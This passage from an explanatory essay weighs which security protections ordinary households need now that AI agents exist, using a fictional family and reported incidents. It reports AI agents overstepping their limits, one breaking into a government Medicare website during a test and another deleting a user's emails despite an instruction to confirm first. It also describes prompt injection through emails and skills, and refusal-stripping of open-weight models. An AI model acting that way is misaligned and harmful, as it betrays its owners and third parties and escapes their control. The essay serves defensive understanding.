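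Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable", though he considered the direct effects minor. The government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator. Its agencies also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

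The incident is relevant to consumers because the assignment was ordinary. Someone writing a school essay could ask an agent to research the same subject. But this was a company's test, and an agent in a test may have a different model, different tools and fewer restrictions than a product on sale. We also can't estimate from a single breach how often such a task goes wrong.

The agent broke into someone else's website, which was presumably vulnerable already, so this isn't really an example of an agent enlarging its owner's attack surface either. The danger to an owner is different. If Daniel's agent did something similar, he might have to explain to the police why his laptop had broken into a government website. Summer Yue's deleted emails are closer to what most owners should expect, because she was using a publicly available agent on her own inbox. Her instruction to confirm first was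 only a request to the model, so it did not block the deletions.

### When the victim has the AI

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American investigators blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The thieves didn't need an agent to make up for a lack of skill, but the case is relevant here because they used Binance's own AI.

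The attack began in June, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). An employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant passwords, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet software. In September they offered another engineer a fake job interview, with an assignment that contained malicious code. In October they used that engineer's computer to exploit an internal AI tool.

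The headline about vibe coding (getting AI to write software from plain descriptions) is a little misleading. The employee was trying to install an AI coding tool, and the theft didn't depend on a flaw in anything AI had written.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. On 20 October the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal says that AI wasn't required for any of the other steps, which included tampered software, a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Binance's *Security Incident Update* says that the attacker was apparently able to submit unauthorised withdrawals through an engineer's laptop, and that the company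 would cover all the losses.

Segal's point is reasonable, but the AI tool was one step in an operation that took months, and attackers that patient might have found another way to reach those computers. Too much access may have mattered more. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that, according to the company's co-CEO, Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during its push to adopt AI. That doesn't show the thieves used those permissions.

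Something similar could happen to Daniel on a much smaller scale. He and Ruth have always worried that a burglar might take the laptop. Until now, a burglar who got past the password would have had to search the files and guess which accounts mattered. With OpenClaw installed, the burglar could ask the agent, which is already connected to Daniel's mail.

### Whether these are old failures in a new place

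One reply to the objection is that securing agents is "not a new challenge", as Cisco's security research group, Talos, writes. A company should give an agent only the access its role requires, just as it wouldn't give a new employee the keys to all its data. A compromised agent should then be able to do no more damage than a compromised employee.

The reply has a lot going for it. The term "confused deputy" dates from 1988, and most of the failures above have older equivalents.

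| Failure | Older equivalent | Whether the older remedy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Control page open to the internet | Router settings open to the internet | Yes, the owner can close it |
| AI tool misused inside a company | Employee account with too much access | Mostly, if the company limits the tool's access |
| Malicious skill | Malicious app | Partly, because a check of the files may miss what the wording makes an agent do |
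| Instruction hidden in an email | Phishing | Partly, because limits reduce the damage but the agent may still obey |

The reply is weakest on the last two. Badhe and colleagues point out that a digital signature can confirm that nobody has tampered with a skill, but it can't show how a model will interpret the skill's description. Cisco Talos also accepts that simple lists of allowed and forbidden actions may not be enough, since an agent can carry out the same task differently each time. It suggests that a person or a separate model review risky steps.

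Researchers disagree about how much of this developers can fix. Li and colleagues think the worst problems come from the skill format itself and that small improvements alone won't fix them. In a more encouraging experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the agents the same text as a direct request instead of a skill, and only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities remained exploitable. Most of the flaws therefore depended on how the software handles skills, which developers can change, but the other 33 suggest that changing it wouldn't be enough.

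But even if every one of these failures is old, it doesn't follow that the attack surface stays the same, because that depends on how many places there are to attack, not on what kind of weakness each one has. If Ruth and Daniel added a back door with an ordinary lock, burglars would have another way in, however well everyone understood the lock.

It is also advice for organisations, which have job roles, access rules and someone to enforce them. Daniel has one account on one laptop, and his agent can probably open anything he can.

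### Whose attack surface changes

Daniel's attack surface has grown to include a control page, a memory that other people's messages can influence, and any skills he installs. Strangers could always write to his inbox, but a message there can now lead to an action without his reading it. The agent adds methods, channels and untrusted data, so the attack surface is larger by Manadhata and Wing's measure too.

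Ruth hasn't installed anything, but the laptop also holds her clients' payroll files. If Daniel's agent can read them, a single email to Daniel could expose the wages of people neither of them has met. Friends who write to him in confidence are also at risk, although less of their information is at stake. They can't change his settings and may not know that he has an agent. EFF's question about allies applies to all of them, because their security now depends partly on how carefully he set up the agent.

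The argument's claim about the attack surface still holds for people who are only the targets of agents. The Belgians who received BabidiGhost's fake fines had the same inboxes as before, and a stranger's agent that probes the family's router does not add a weakness to it. The claim fails if someone these people trust with their data gives an agent access to that data, which may become hard to avoid. Ruth could perhaps persuade Daniel to remove OpenClaw, but she could not persuade her bank to give up its agents.

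## Which protections should come first

Cheaper attacks put more ordinary people at risk and, according to the fourth premise, also change which protections matter most. For most people the change is probably small. The top protections are largely those specialists already recommended, although old devices deserve more attention than they used to get. Anyone who installs an agent also has a new task, which may need to come first.

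### Old advice, now urgent

In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), leaders of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn that AI will transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They ask organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, deal with systems that no longer get fixes, tighten control over who can log in to what, and prepare for break-ins. The agencies write that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

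The advice is the same despite such a large change in the threat, possibly because organisations never took it. A commenter on Schneier on Security complained that organisations had neglected for too long to reduce their attack surface, and that doing so doesn't require AI.

A warning that makes every protection on a list twice as urgent doesn't change their order. But a defender who takes the warning seriously may put more into security and get further down the list. With a second evening, for example, Ruth and Daniel would have got to the router without changing their priorities.

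AI changes which protections should come first only if it makes some more urgent than others, and the agencies give reasons to think it does. They want flaws fixed faster because AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack, and they call unsupported systems "easy targets". Their advice on controlling logins doesn't depend on AI in the same way. But they don't rank the five actions, so we can't conclude that they have changed the order.

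The statement is for boards and executives, but most of its advice can be adapted for a household. Ruth can turn on automatic updates, replace the router and check who can get into her accounts. The agencies don't mention checking whether a caller is genuine, which matters a good deal to a family that gets scam messages every week.

### How long known flaws stay open

The best evidence that fixes have become more urgent is Verizon's finding that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Verizon's announcement doesn't give the number of attacks behind this claim, so it may describe the fastest attackers rather than typical ones.

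Organisations have meanwhile become slower at fixing security flaws. Verizon examined flaws that CISA, the American cyber security agency, lists as having been used by attackers. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median presumably excludes flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so the real delay is probably longer.

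AI is probably not the main reason for the slowdown. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before, and according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Because of that timing, AI probably also doesn't explain why software flaws have become the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches, while the share that began with stolen login details fell to 13%. The surge is likely to make both problems worse, because each newly discovered flaw means another fix to install.

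Installing security fixes quickly matters more when attackers write exploits quickly. Suppose a company takes 43 days to fix a newly published flaw. If attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, the fix arrives in time, and installing it within a week would make no difference. If they need only one day, the company is exposed for 42 days, and installing the fix within a week would reduce that to six. Faster exploits can therefore change where quick updates rank among protections.

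A household's phones and browsers can usually update themselves, though its router usually can't. A company may have to test a fix before installing it, so households may get phone and browser fixes sooner.

Verizon's findings on small organisations are closer to Ruth's situation. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon as saying that many ransomware attacks on them are opportunistic. The attackers chose victims because they had compromised login details (38%) or unfixed flaws in edge devices (29%), which connect a network to the internet, not because of their industry or revenue. Ruth's business is very small, and her edge device is the old router.

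Verizon sums up its advice as "Refinement, not revolution", and still considers basic precautions the most effective defence. Its data end in late 2025, before RAND's retest and all four recorded campaigns, so they can't show whether that advice is still enough. They do suggest two refinements, which are fixing flaws faster and replacing equipment that can't be fixed.

### Six protections for three people

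A rough scoring exercise can show which conditions would change the order. The scores below are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's real risk.

The six protections are automatic updates, passkeys, checking calls and payment requests by a second route, reviewing shared access, removing old devices, and limiting an agent's permissions. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key stored on the user's phone or computer. It works only with the genuine website, and the user has no password to type into a fake one. Checking by a second route could mean phoning a client on a saved number before paying an invoice that came by email.

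Each protection has a benefit score from 1 to 10, for how much harm it would prevent relative to the work involved, and a likelihood score from 0 to 10, for the chance of the attack or accident it guards against. The total is the product of the two. Of the two scores, only likelihood changes after agents arrive. Ruth represents the average user, Leila is leaving Mark, and Daniel installs OpenClaw.

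| Protection | Benefit | Likelihood for Ruth, before → after | Likelihood for Leila | Likelihood for Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 6 |
| Passkeys | 7 | 6 → 7 | 8 → 9 | 6 → 7 |
| Checks by a second route | 7 | 5 → 8 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| Reviewing shared access | 5 (9 for Leila) | 2 → 2 | 10 → 10 | 4 → 4 |
| Removing old devices | 5 | 1 → 5 | 5 → 8 | 1 → 5 |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 6 |

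These scores produce the following totals and ranks.

| Protection | Ruth, before → after | Leila | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 32 (3rd) → 48 (3rd) | 32 (3rd) → 56 (3rd) | 32 (2nd) → 48 (3rd) |
| Passkeys | 42 (1st) → 49 (2nd) | 56 (2nd) → 63 (2nd) | 42 (1st) → 49 (2nd) |
| Checks by a second route | 35 (2nd) → 56 (1st) | 28 (4th) → 42 (4th) | 28 (3rd) → 42 (4th) |
| Reviewing shared access | 10 (4th) → 10 (5th) | 90 (1st) → 90 (1st) | 20 (4th) → 20 (6th) |
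| Removing old devices | 5 (5th) → 25 (4th) | 25 (5th) → 40 (5th) | 5 (5th) → 25 (5th) |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed → 54 (1st) |

For Ruth, checks by a second route overtake passkeys because the scores include a large rise in the likelihood of convincing, personal scams. If that likelihood rose only to 7, the two would tie, and at 6 passkeys would stay first. There is some evidence that these scams work. Verizon found that in simulated attacks, the median success rate of voice calls and text messages was 40% higher than that of emails. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) mentions a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a fake version of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble. But cloning a voice doesn't take an agent, so this change has more to do with AI in general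 than with agents.

Ruth's ranking also depends on her job handling other people's payrolls. With Daniel's likelihoods for scams (4 → 6), her top three would be passkeys, updates and second-route checks, in that order, both before and after agents. On these assumptions, agents don't change the top three for someone with an ordinary job.

Old devices overtake shared access on Ruth's list once their likelihood reaches 3. This ranking assumes that unsupported or obscure equipment becomes worth attacking when an agent does the work, which the evidence supports fairly well, and that Daniel's agent can't open her payroll files. If it could, the likelihood for shared access might rise from 2 to 6, giving a score of 30 and putting shared access ahead of old devices again.

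Leila's order doesn't change. Mark already has access to the accounts they share, and even if every other likelihood rose to 10, the highest competing score would be 80, for updates. Her first priority therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about agents, but the rest of her list does, since one more point of likelihood would put updates above passkeys. The ranking leaves out timing. Removing Mark's access could provoke him, so she should plan when to do it with someone trained to support survivors.

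Limiting the agent's permissions ranks first for Daniel, based on an assumed likelihood of 6 that something will go wrong through prompt injection or the agent's own mistake. At 5 it would rank third, and at 3 fourth. Nobody knows how often attackers target private owners' agents, so this is the least certain likelihood in the table. The high benefit score is easier to defend, because changing a few settings is quick and helps with both attacks and accidents. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

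### Protections that relied on attackers giving up

The exercise assumed that agents don't change how much each protection helps. That is reasonable for a passkey, but not for a protection that worked mainly because attacks were tedious to carry out.

Like Daniel's old security answers, many everyday habits take mainly patience to exploit, so they protect people much less against an agent. Some people add a website's name to the end of one favourite password, or leave a scan of their passport among thousands of emails. Waiting a month to install an update was also safer when attackers took months to write an exploit.

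Other protections depend on work that agents don't make much easier. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 16 random letters and digits, and a machine making a trillion guesses a second would need about 1.5 billion years to try them all. Knowing the names of Ruth's pets wouldn't help an agent guess her password, because a random password has nothing to do with her. She could still type it into a fake website, which is why a passkey is better.

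Some protections work no matter how hard an attacker tries. Nobody can break into a router that is unplugged, or read files through an agent that has no access to them. But each of these protections blocks only one route of attack. A passkey on an email account does little good if a stranger can still reset the account by answering security questions. Repeated attempts can defeat a protection that rarely fails, so the user should change the recovery method when adding the passkey.

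Checking by a second route is harder to classify. It works even against a perfect imitation of someone's voice, if Ruth calls a number she already had. But she has to remember to do this while someone is frightening or rushing her, and an agent can try again the next day with a different story. If her bank requires a second confirmation before paying anyone new, that check doesn't depend on her memory.

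### What individuals and companies can each do

Banks, phone networks and manufacturers can protect people who have never heard of passkeys. DJI could fix its vacuums for every owner at once. The Five Eyes agencies want products to be secure by design and by default, which would take much of this work away from individuals. For scam calls, Rescorla suggests that phone networks verify more callers' numbers and that phones show more clearly which calls are unverified. He doesn't expect this to solve the problem completely.

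Companies' recent security record is not very reassuring. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, after such breaches rose 60% in one year. Only 23% of these third parties fully fixed missing or poorly secured second login steps on their cloud accounts. Half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months to fix. Ruth can't see any of this from outside, so she can't easily choose a safer company. Rules or liability for companies would probably protect people more than advice to consumers.

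AI developers could act earlier still, before an attack reaches a household or its bank. They can use guardrails to refuse harmful requests, ban the accounts of people they catch misusing their models, and limit the models' strongest hacking abilities to users who have verified their identity and their reason for needing access.

Verified access is the most promising of these for defenders, because a developer can let a software company search its own products for flaws without offering the same help to everyone. But developers will trust fewer people with more dangerous abilities, and private individuals will usually be the last to get access. Ruth would benefit only if the companies that make her software had access and used it.

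Bans are useful against someone with a single account. They did little to stop the man in Addis Ababa, who used stolen copies of Claude, or BabidiGhost, who carried on after a supplier cut him off.

### Why guardrails may only buy time

Rescorla argues that developers can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He calls guardrails on a hosted model "modestly effective", but people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and the same model may respond differently to the same words. Users of an open-weight model can skip the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, with little loss of ability. Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so one that seems safe today may stop being safe when someone finds a better way to alter it. He concludes that policy should focus on the harm that misuse causes.

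The word "sophisticated" matters because the argument about ordinary users concerns unsophisticated people. A refusal that barely slows an expert might be enough to stop the boy at school. But a beginner can use a model that someone else has already stripped of its guardrails and shared. BabidiGhost used software that overrode refusals, and Schneier expects people to pass around unrestricted models the way script kiddies once passed around tools.

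Hardware is a bigger obstacle for beginners, at least with the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, over 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A beginner would have to rent machines from a company, which could close the account. Smaller models run on laptops, so this obstacle will shrink if they keep improving.

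Schneier also considered making models unable to hack at all, but rejected the idea because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Moonshot has since tried a partial version. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The models solved the following shares of the tasks on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

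| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If a long attack needed five such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, the chance of completing it would fall from about 61% to 35%. But agents do get second attempts. The released model also still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of Moonshot's improvement.

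Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it succeeded, since the DeepSeek model scored higher. But an attacker can choose the DeepSeek model, so one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't follow. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's essay, also expected people to train the missing knowledge back into models like Moonshot's at little expense.

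Governments could require restraint from everyone. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. The proposal is only a draft, and it is unclear how it would apply to a general-purpose model that can do such work.

A newer test suggests that Moonshot's cuts gained little time. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new practice networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its latest results suggest that the gap is still about the same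 size.

Attackers will have to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model as good as today's best, which leaves plenty of time for an organisation that fixes a flaw in 43 days. A company that takes eight months to deal with weak passwords will be too late, as will a family that puts off replacing a router until next year. If the gap stays the same, by about the middle of 2027 people could be running open-weight models as capable as the ones that broke into Zero Energy.

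Guardrails and verified access are worth having, and they may well keep out many beginners for a while. But they are a poor reason for Ruth to leave anything off her list, because limits on one model don't restrict another.

### Whether households get help from defenders' agents

Agents also help defenders, which could reduce the need to reorder protections. Someone posting as Dave under Schneier's essay wrote that he had just spent six months using AI to check his organisation's code, and expected it to be much harder to attack as a result. Developers can also use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent the memory errors behind many of the flaws that AI finds. Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most projects. Rescorla describes how developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a widely used programming tool, to a safer language in less than two weeks. It is less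 clear that the results are secure, since people struggle to review so much new code.

Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now. They have tools similar to the defenders', so they are likely to find the same flaws and can use them before everyone has installed a fix. He argues that Mozilla's success with Firefox is a poor counterexample because Mozilla had early access to the model. Defenders might catch up in the longer run if a program contains a finite number of flaws and AI can find nearly all of them.

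Robinson distinguished people who develop software from people who only use it. A developer can spend months looking for flaws in private and spread the cost over every customer, while a user has to respond after an attack method is already known, usually in a hurry, and pay for it alone. He concluded that AI defence would be too slow and expensive for all but the largest user organisations, which would exclude nearly every household.

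On this view, Ruth gets most of her help through other people's products. Her browser installs fixes for flaws that AI found, and her bank may use AI to notice an unusual payment. Owners of cheap cameras and obscure browser extensions probably get much less help, because a small company may never look for flaws or may have gone out of business. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help here by letting more organisations check old, neglected software. But finding a flaw in a router its manufacturer no longer supports won't by itself get its owners an update.

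Robinson may be too pessimistic about price, since agents have become much cheaper. An agent could check a family's settings every week or monitor router traffic that nobody watches now. But it would need access to their accounts and network, and it would become another target for attackers. Ruth can get some of the benefit with much less risk by asking an ordinary chatbot, with no access to her accounts or network, which of her devices still receive updates. She would then need to confirm the answer on the manufacturer's website and replace the router.
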